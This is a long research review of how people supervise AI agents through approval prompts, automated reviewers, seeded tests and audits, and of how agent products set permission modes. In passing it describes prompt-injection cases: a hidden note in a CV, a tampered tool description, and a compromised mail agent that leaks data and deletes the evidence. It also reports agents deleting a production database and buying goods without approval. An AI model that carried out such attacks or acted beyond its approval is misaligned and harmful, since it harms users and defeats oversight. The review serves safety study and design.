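Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system poorly because one assumes that it is working. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. It appears when people have other tasks to do at the same time and give those tasks the attention the automated one should get. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. According to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an online reference article, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) found that people were slow to notice even a single failure of an automated system.

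Agent users are normally in this situation, since people delegate tasks so they can do something else. Complacency also differs from a shift in criterion. A complacent user barely looks at the request, while someone with a strict criterion may look carefully, notice something odd and approve it anyway because odd requests have always turned out to be fine.

Both problems get worse as agents improve. Suppose a better model cuts the share of dangerous requests from 1% to 0.1%, and a miss is still 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The best criterion for flagging a request becomes stricter, and the catch rate drops from 84% to 44%. Dangerous requests fall tenfold, but the number that get through falls less than threefold, from about 1.6 to about 0.6 per 1,000 requests. This calculation assumes an ideal reviewer, and a real one may also check less because they have come to trust the agent.

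Making agents more reliable is still worthwhile. Even if the user stopped reading requests altogether, the improved agent would let through only one dangerous action in 1,000, fewer than the old agent did with an ideal reviewer. The risk is that the user or their employer still counts on the review to catch most errors, and therefore gives the agent more dangerous work.

### Is reading a command like searching an X-ray?

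Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures, while approval prompts mostly contain text. A short command needs little searching, but a 300-line script or a long list of file changes needs much more, and a user can quit early by reading only the first screen before approving all of it.

The shift in criterion seems more likely to carry over, because it also occurs when people judge the meaning of words. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues (2016) in which people read a series of words and responded whenever one named a four-legged animal. They became more reluctant to respond over time. Recognising such a word is still far easier than judging whether a shell command will delete the wrong directory.

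Some evidence also points the other way. Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items one at a time into categories, and found that when one category became rare, people began to include milder cases in it. A reviewer who behaved like this would refuse more harmless requests as dangerous ones became rarer. Caruso and colleagues attribute much of the difference to feedback. In tasks of this kind, people broaden the rare category when nobody tells them whether they were right, and narrow it when somebody does. Approving an agent's action is arguably closer to sorting than to searching, so the feedback reviewers get may matter a great deal.

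The results users see after each decision probably teach them to approve. When a user allows a harmless command, it usually works and the task moves forward, but refusing one stalls the task and shows the user that they were wrong. If the user approves a dangerous action, there may be no visible sign of harm, for example when the agent sends private data to an outsider, so the user can mistake a serious error for another good decision.

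Many agents have no equivalent of Fleck and Mitroff's correction key. If someone clicks "approve" and notices the problem half a second later, the command may already have run. Whether the mistake matters then depends on whether the action can be undone.

In the mammography study, the rare cancers were no harder to recognise, because they were the same ones that the specialists later saw in the session. Attackers, however, can use a prompt injection to make a dangerous request look routine, which lowers d′ itself. If d′ falls from 2 to 1 in the example with 1% dangerous requests and costly misses, even a reviewer with the best possible criterion catches only about 70% of the dangerous requests and refuses 31% of the harmless ones.

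## Measuring whether people scrutinise the agent actions they approve

The approval rate doesn't indicate the catch rate, even when reviewers also refuse some harmless requests. Suppose ten of an agent's 1,000 requests are for dangerous actions. A careful reviewer refuses nine of the ten and, to be safe, 2% of the 990 harmless requests. That is about 29 refusals, so the approval rate is 97.1%. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random has almost the same approval rate, 97%, but catches only 0.3 of the ten dangerous actions on average.

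Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see, and suggests that many of them are clicking reflexively. That is plausible, but the careful reviewer in the example would have the same approval rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93%, and the rise could mean that people have become less careful or that the agent now proposes fewer actions worth refusing. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't agree to everything, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

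### One dangerous command per person

In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial that measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

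The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 11.5% to 15.7%, so sampling error doesn't explain the low rate. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a model that can stand in for the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table is calculated from those figures.

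| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

If a refusal from either the person or the automated reviewer were enough to stop a command, the two together would stop 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than six. The commands that the reviewer missed were probably harder for people too, so a person is a weaker backup than one would expect from people's overall catch rate.

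The human catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't account for most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Differences between testers may also have contributed to the decline. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the command at random within the session, and testers who approve without reading get through more prompts in the same time, so those who had already seen 50 may have been less careful from the start.

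As in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, the setting may have made people careless, since the project wasn't theirs and a deleted directory or a leaked password wouldn't have harmed them. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could instead have made them more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, which is enough to estimate the group's catch rate but far too little to estimate any individual's.

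A more serious problem is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the automated reviewer. A catch rate is hard to interpret without one, since a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The use of an outside vendor and the published counts make the result more credible, but an independent team might have chosen different commands or given people more reason to care. A gap of 75 percentage points probably wouldn't disappear under better conditions, but the 13.6% figure could easily be wrong for an engineer working on their own company's servers.

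People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day of e-mail, travel and errands. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of these. The prompts described every action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went too far, so the low-prevalence effect was unlikely to occur.

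The right answer in Yan's experiment was also more debatable. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The task hadn't requested this call, but many people would welcome it. When reasonable people could disagree about an action, a low catch rate may only show that participants disagreed with the researcher.

### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

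In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their own agent against them. They built nine scenarios with working agents and realistic files, and 303 participants completed three scenarios each. In one, a hidden note in a CV led a recruitment agent to favour a candidate. In another, a tampered tool description led a travel agent to inflate the price of one option so that the user would pick another. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

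Each participant received one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a reminder next to each of the agent's answers, or a dialog that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. Of those who saw only the disclaimer, 8.6% perceived an attack, meaning they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about one, and only 2.7% identified it by describing how it worked. With the interrupting dialog, 25.0% perceived an attack and 17.2% identified it. The dialog helped most where the output was easy to check, such as a cover letter, and much less with travel plans and e-mail. These comparisons are uncertain because the paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

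The researchers measured whether people noticed something wrong, so neither percentage is a catch rate for approval prompts. Someone who felt uneasy could still have accepted the agent's work. In some scenarios, people also had little to notice. The mail agent, for example, leaked information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence. The low figures therefore partly reflect how much a compromised agent can do without its user seeing it.

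Judging by the experiment, an organisation probably can't measure scrutiny by asking people how careful they are. Participants who were confident beforehand that they could spot problems with AI noticed about 8% of attacks, compared with about 9% for less confident participants. Some participants who missed the attacks trusted the agent more because of the warnings, which they took as a sign of a well-designed system.

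### Checking a lot and still missing the defect

Programmers can be just as wrong about their own checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

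Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, but often not the kind that would expose the defect. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 of the 71 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

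Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results for the first three tasks. Practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

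These participants were reviewing finished code, and people who do that well may still approve actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. An employer therefore can't assume that a team with good code review also scrutinises commands, some of which leave no trace in the code.

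Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts. All these figures are self-reports, and people judged their own vigilance badly in the two experiments, so the real numbers could well be worse.

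### Interrupting instead of approving

A user who stops reading prompts may still supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how Claude Code users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

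Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users can approve fewer actions manually and still supervise the agent, and a company that measured only approvals would miss much of that supervision.

However, the interruptions may have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings start everyone off with manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable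 with autonomy from the start than those who gave up earlier.

The survey by Wu and colleagues is some evidence against the more reassuring interpretation. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy generally approved more actions without close review when prompts did appear, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. Of all respondents, 57% said that they monitored the agent's output and intervened when needed. But only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for intervening, compared with 65% who intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task.

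Counting interruptions has the same weakness as counting approvals, because the number depends on the agent as well as the person. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions probably fell because there was less to correct, although a fall could also mean worse supervision. Timing matters too, because an interruption can save a long task that has gone wrong but comes too late for an e-mail the agent has already sent.

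### Decision time and opened details

The easiest measure to collect is how long people take to answer, since the software can record it for every prompt. It works best for identifying approvals that were too fast for the person to have read the request. For example, someone who approves a 300-line script in one second hasn't read it, even if they later say they did.

People tend to do better when they spend longer. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, added attention checks to a tool that suggests code to students. Students who spent longer on the suggestions did better on the checks, and those who accepted suggestions more often did worse. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone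 into fixing the defect, though, so the difference isn't purely a measure of how carefully people looked.

A long decision time can mean that the user was away from the screen. Even time spent on the prompt doesn't guarantee a better answer. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds per prompt when they had to approve all 18 actions. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out for human review, and spent about 12 seconds on each. The second group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, a slightly smaller share than the first group. If an employer sets a minimum time, people can meet it by waiting before they click.

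Software can also record whether someone opened the attachment, the list of file changes or the full command. This record is more informative when the reviewer has to click to see the deciding fact, as with the raw invoice rows inside report.csv. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected changes line by line were less likely to let through several kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands.

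But people can open the details without understanding them, as the programmers who ran the wrong tests showed. The measure also penalises people who skip the details because the prompt already tells them enough, and anyone can game it by opening a panel and closing it again. Recording more of what people do may not solve this. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart activity. The amount of typing and cursor movement didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and neither gaze nor heart activity was a reliable marker. Apart from total time, the clearest sign was a larger share of time without typing, perhaps because people had stopped to read and think.

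### Seeded tests and the airport precedent

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly by placing a known dangerous request among real ones without executing it. Airports have long done something similar, called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture.

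Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for an individual require at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

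If 3% of prompts were seeded tests, an ordinary agent user would have to answer about 3,300 prompts to complete 100 tests, which would take about three months at 50 prompts per working day. Estimating the catch rate of a whole company is much easier. Anthropic's trial used only one test per person and still estimated the group's rate to within about two percentage points.

Scores on seeded tests predict performance on real objects. The airport ran covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose projected-image scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so someone who scores 90% on projected images may find fewer than 90% of real weapons.

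One reason is that some of the fake images are recognisably fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from an airport and judged that about 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, so they have a reason to learn what the fakes look like. Buser and colleagues found that average scores rose over the four years, but couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. Agent users could similarly learn to recognise seeded commands if, for example, the commands kept naming folders that didn't exist in their project.

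People can also raise their score by refusing anything slightly unusual. To detect this, an organisation also has to count refusals of harmless requests, which wasn't possible with the airport data. Frequent tests also make dangerous requests less rare, so people who expect them may catch more than they would without the tests. That is good for safety, but the score then doesn't apply to teams that aren't tested.

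Anthropic's seeded trial changed only the displayed text, so it tested whether people notice a command that looks dangerous. It couldn't test the invoice case, where the prompt looks normal and the problem is inside the attachment. Testing that case would require a realistic dangerous file and a history of how the agent produced it. In real use, the system would also have to show the original request after each test, or the agent might carry out an action the user had never seen.

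AI companies could run such tests on their own staff, who increasingly supervise agents with the help of automated monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as code changes with a backdoor, throughout the agents' work and reporting the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. According to the paper, no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's trial doesn't count as one, because its participants were hired testers responding to approval prompts.

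### Auditing what people approved

An audit examines real actions after people have decided on them, so its results don't depend on how convincing a fake is. Auditors can also take more time than the user had, open every file and see what happened next. But they need records, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that used manual approval with sessions that used an automated reviewer. Its safety systems had flagged all of the sessions, and the users had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live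 company database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer.

This comparison is closer to real work than the trial with paid testers, but harder to interpret. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are probably far more dangerous than average. The grader and the automated reviewer are also both models. If they share a blind spot, the grader would also miss harmful actions that the reviewer let through, which would make the reviewer look better than it is.

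A random sample of approved actions avoids the problem of flagging but contains few harmful ones. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none. Auditors who review so many harmless cases are also subject to the low-prevalence effect. They can concentrate on deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, but they would then miss harm in categories that nobody thought to check.

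An audit of approved actions can't show what share of dangerous actions people catch, because it leaves out the ones they refused. Auditors need to examine refusals too, and judge each decision by what the person could have known at the time. The easiest way to game an audit is to control what goes into it. A team might leave failed tasks out of the log, or write its instructions so broadly that almost anything the agent does counts as something the user requested.

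## Which actions need approval: modes and risk levels in agent products

If an agent asks for approval of every action, people are more likely to miss the rare dangerous request, but if it asks too rarely, dangerous actions run without review. Product makers therefore sort actions by risk, using several criteria that sometimes conflict.

### What makes an action risky

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Its design sends a person only the actions that no deny or allow rule covers. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse risk categories stop safe actions and that very fine ones are hard to maintain.

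Anthropic graded the harm done in Claude Code sessions on a single scale that combined both criteria. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because the user can reverse it and it affects nothing outside their workspace. Deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

An action's risk also depends on where it sends data. According to Anthropic's documentation, the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode trusts the project folder and the online repositories that were connected when the session started. It treats everything else as external, including any repository the agent connects later. Without this rule, an agent could connect an attacker's repository and then send it the code as a routine upload.

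The reviewer is stricter when an action could affect other people. On a shared computing cluster, for example, it blocks changes that affect more than the job the user named, but lets the agent delete jobs it created earlier in the same session.

Finally, whether an action is blocked can depend on how precisely the user asked for it. By default, the reviewer blocks a force push, which can overwrite the history of a shared project. To lift the block, the user has to name the branch as well as tell the agent "you can force-push". Even then, the permission normally covers only one push.

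These criteria can rank the same actions differently. Nobody can reliably unsend an e-mail, but most are harmless. Buying a $2,000 laptop puts more money at risk, but the laptop may be refundable for a month. Sending the e-mail therefore needs approval more than buying the laptop if actions are ranked by reversibility, and the order is reversed if they are ranked by possible loss.

Approval rules can differ even between two modes of the same product. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode lets the agent delete files inside the project folder without asking. Auto mode also allows ordinary file operations there, but its reviewer blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A user who switches from auto mode to "accept edits" may get more prompts overall but less protection for those files.

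Read-only actions can expose data even though they change nothing. For instance, a web request can include a customer's name in its URL. Anthropic's reviewer allows read-only web requests by default. But it blocks the agent from posting a link to a public sharing service if the link contains the shared content, unless the user named that service.

Developers also have to decide how much weight to give a user's request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that approves nominally risky actions if the user explicitly requested them. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. The user can run these only by leaving auto mode or typing the command themselves. OpenAI's *Auto-review*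 documentation also allows for refusals that users can't override, so the two approaches differ in degree. A firm ban protects users who misjudge a request, but someone with a good reason to take a banned action may switch the reviewer off, which also removes its checks on everything else.

### Approval modes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code users can change approval mode with a keystroke. The "bypass permissions" mode, at the other extreme from manual mode, runs almost everything without asking. Despite its similar-sounding name, "don't ask" mode refuses every action that would otherwise raise a prompt, which suits automated runs where nobody is there to answer. Deny rules apply in every mode.

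In Codex, the sandbox limit and the approval policy are separate settings. According to OpenAI's (2026) account of how its own staff use Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when it must ask for approval, for instance before acting outside the sandbox. In the default mode, Codex can read files, edit the project and run local commands without asking, but it has no network access.

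Because approval and sandboxing are separate settings, the number of prompts doesn't show how much freedom an agent has. A user who turns off approval requests but keeps the sandbox sees no prompts, and neither does a user who gives the agent full access without a sandbox.

A sandbox can remove most approval prompts by itself. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. With an automated reviewer, the agent stopped to ask the user in only three cases.

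The boundary is a crude measure of risk, though. A harmless request to google.com crosses it, but an agent can ruin a day's unsaved work without leaving the project folder.

The table shows how the main modes treat actions. It also includes Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, as the *Operator system card* described it.

| Product and mode | Date | Runs without asking | Asks the user | Blocked |
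|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | Nov 2026 | Most read-only actions | Most file edits, commands and network access | Anything a deny rule matches |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Nov 2026 | Also edits, moves and deletions in the project folder | Most other commands and network access | Anything a deny rule matches |
| Claude Code, auto | Nov 2026 | Most reads, project edits, and actions the reviewer allows | Actions that match an ask rule, and the first read outside the project | Actions the reviewer judges too risky, such as unrequested production changes |
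| Claude Code, don't ask | Nov 2026 | Actions that need no approval, or that an allow rule covers | Nothing | Everything else |
| Codex, default | Apr 2026 | Reads, project edits and local commands in the sandbox | Actions that cross the sandbox boundary | Commands and websites that rules forbid |
| Codex, automated reviewer | May 2026 | Also boundary crossings the reviewer approves | Permission to control other apps on the computer | Boundary crossings the reviewer refuses |
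| Operator | Jan 2025 | Ordinary browsing | Payments, e-mails and calendar deletions | Stock trades |

When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve the action afterwards. Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

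### Agents that browse, buy and send messages

When an agent works in a browser or in somebody's accounts, nearly everything useful happens outside the project folder, so the folder is little help in deciding which actions need approval. Makers of these agents rely more on the type of action. Perhaps the simplest rule is that of the French company Mistral, whose agent Work asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to *Safety and approvals*.

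OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Each Dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and plugins link it to over 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. When the user isn't working with it, a Dot uses read-only tools to search the connected apps for ways to help, according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). One early tester's Dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

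According to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), users must also approve purchases made through Wallet, a payment feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can write and a separate check that takes place before a Dot acts.

Whether the user asked for an action is a much less useful criterion when an agent finds its own tasks. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Because the user never asked for a refund, they have to decide whether they want one, as well as whether the request is accurate and safe to send.

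An always-on agent will also ask for approval when nobody is there. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, which covers a 2025 OpenAI product, notes that the agent could in some cases continue without the feedback it had asked for. This keeps work moving, but it treats a missing reply as approval. In unattended runs, Claude Code now starts in manual mode and refuses any action that needs approval, unless someone has arranged for approval in advance.

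### Three actions compared

Programming agents routinely run a project's tests. In manual mode, Claude Code asks first unless an allow rule covers the command, while in auto mode the reviewer would normally let it run. Codex runs the tests without asking if they need only the project's files, but has to ask if they contact an online database. Like any script, the tests can still do harm, especially if the agent has just written some of the code.

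Deleting a shared branch is harder to classify. A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and deleting a shared one can take colleagues' work out of reach. Somebody often still has a copy, so the damage may be reversible, but only if people notice it in time. In manual mode, Claude Code would ask first. In auto mode, Anthropic's list of blocked actions includes force pushes but not the deletion of a remote branch. The deletion probably falls under a more general rule, under which the reviewer blocks deleting lasting resources that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. The reviewer might therefore allow it if the user said "delete the branch old-login", but shouldn't if the user only said "clean up the repository". In Codex, the deletion needs network access, so it would normally go to the user or the automated reviewer for approval.

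In the earlier invoice example, an agent is about to e-mail report.csv to an auditor. Mistral's agent would ask for approval because the action sends something, and Operator's policy also required confirmation for e-mails. Claude Code in auto mode wouldn't necessarily ask. Its reviewer checks whether the user authorised sending the sensitive details to that recipient, and treats a stated restriction such as "summary totals only" as a reason to block. This check is much closer to what the user cares about than a rule covering every e-mail, but it works only if the reviewer can detect that the file contains raw rows.

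OpenAI's agents are all supposed to ask the user before making a purchase, which is easier to recognise than a leak. The prompt doesn't depend on whether the agent has misunderstood the user, so the user has to answer it even when the purchase is the right one.

### Who decides that an action is risky

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. The products asked at different moments. Google's Gemini CLI asked before every action in its restricted mode, whereas GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked when an action crossed a sandbox boundary. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked when it estimated that the risk was high. Microsoft's Agent Framework allowed an agent to ask when its confidence was low, which does little to catch mistakes the agent is confident about.

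Products also differed in the responses they allowed. ChatGPT's actions offered only yes or no, while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also let people edit the action. Cursor gave administrators four settings: allow, warn, require extra verification, or deny.

The products also had different defaults. Aider, a programming agent, had no sandbox, while Codex started with tight limits. Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their sample, including one in July 2025 when Replit's agent deleted a production database, to permissive defaults. That is a reason for caution about such defaults, but the researchers don't compare how many people used each kind of product, so their survey can't show how much riskier permissive defaults are.

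Users can learn a fixed list written by a product's maker. Anyone can understand Mistral's rule in a minute, but it requires approval for a calendar reminder as well as for a message to a thousand customers. A list can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's list of blocked actions, which a model applies, has dozens of entries and keeps growing. One version added requests for a cloud machine's own credentials, and a later one added links that contain shared data.

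Users can write rules that fit their own work, but a rule can fail to match a command that is worded slightly differently. OpenAI's documentation for Codex gives the example of a rule for a command that displays a proposed code change. The rule doesn't match if an option naming the repository comes before the word "view". Such a mismatch causes an unnecessary prompt if the rule was meant to allow the command, and would stop the rule from blocking a command it was meant to forbid.

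Rules in ordinary language are easier to write, but products often rely on the agent's own model to follow them. Another model can instead translate the user's wishes into strict rules, but Wang and colleagues cite a system whose generated rules covered only about 71% of the necessary restrictions.

Sometimes a tool's developer decides whether an action needs approval. Codex can ask for approval of an app's action because of a label on the tool. When a tool's label requires user interaction, Claude Code always prompts the user, or refuses the action if it can't prompt. If the developer leaves out the label, the prompt may be missing for everyone who uses the tool.

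A model can consider context, so it can allow an upload to a private repository and block the same upload to a public one. But it is less predictable than a rule. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the reviewing model blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. It finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so it can miss it after Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

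Relying on the acting model to stop itself is even riskier, because a purchase prompt can't help if the model fails to raise it. OpenAI wrote that it was "encouraging the model" to follow Operator's confirmation policy. In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist's Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

The consequences of a model's mistakes also depend on how the product handles ambiguous cases. OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO auto mode for exec approvals* describes an automated reviewer that can approve only low-risk commands, one at a time, and sends anything ambiguous to a person. This should let fewer dangerous commands through than having the model decide ambiguous cases, but it will produce more prompts, and the person answering them can also tire.

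### The change of defaults in 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode instead of manual mode on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers could opt in at first. By November, auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, though sessions still started in manual mode for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week.

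In April, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to determine whether an action was safe. Claude Code still applies fixed rules first, but for many actions that match none of them, the model's verdict now determines whether the action goes ahead, unless the user steps in.

Anthropic justifies the change partly by pointing out that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions had been starting in "bypass permissions" mode, which has almost no checks. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts also push Codex users towards full access. An automated reviewer would add protection for these users. However, the new default doesn't automatically apply to people who have chosen another starting mode, such as bypass, although Claude Code may ask whether they want to switch.

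In auto mode, people see far fewer requests, and those that remain are more likely to concern something unusual, which should make them easier to take seriously. But people who used to read their prompts carefully may lose some protection, because they no longer get a chance to refuse a dangerous action that the reviewer wrongly allows.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. To follow this advice in auto mode, a user has to notice when the work becomes high-stakes, then switch modes or add a rule that forces a prompt. Someone who has stopped paying close attention to the agent could easily miss the shift.

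## How long a permission lasts: once, for a session or always

Designers of AI agents have to decide how long a user's approval lasts. If it covers a single action, the user will soon see the same prompt again, but if it is permanent, the user may never review that kind of action again. Makers of phones and browsers faced this choice long before makers of AI agents did. They have tried asking for permission at installation, asking at first use, and granting permission for one use only.

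### Asking at installation

Before installing an app, early Android phones showed the user a list of the permissions it requested, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Google didn't review the apps itself, so the list was supposed to let people spot an app that requested too much access.

Few people read the permissions list that Android showed when they installed an app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app on their own phones. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Of the ten who knew about it but didn't look, three said they used to. This may be habituation, since about 90% of apps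 showed such a list, but three people are weak evidence.

Reading the list wouldn't have helped everyone, since only eight of 302 people answered all three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. A correct answer had to include every right option and no wrong ones, and about half the answers were at least partly right. But some mistakes were serious. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let an app make calls.

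### Asking at first use

iPhones instead asked when an app first tried to use certain kinds of data, and Android adopted a similar system with version 6.0. Lake (2015), in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, explains that an app could now ask at a moment when the user could see why it needed the permission. Convenience was another reason for the change. People could start using an app without accepting a list, and an update that needed a new permission no longer had to wait for their consent.

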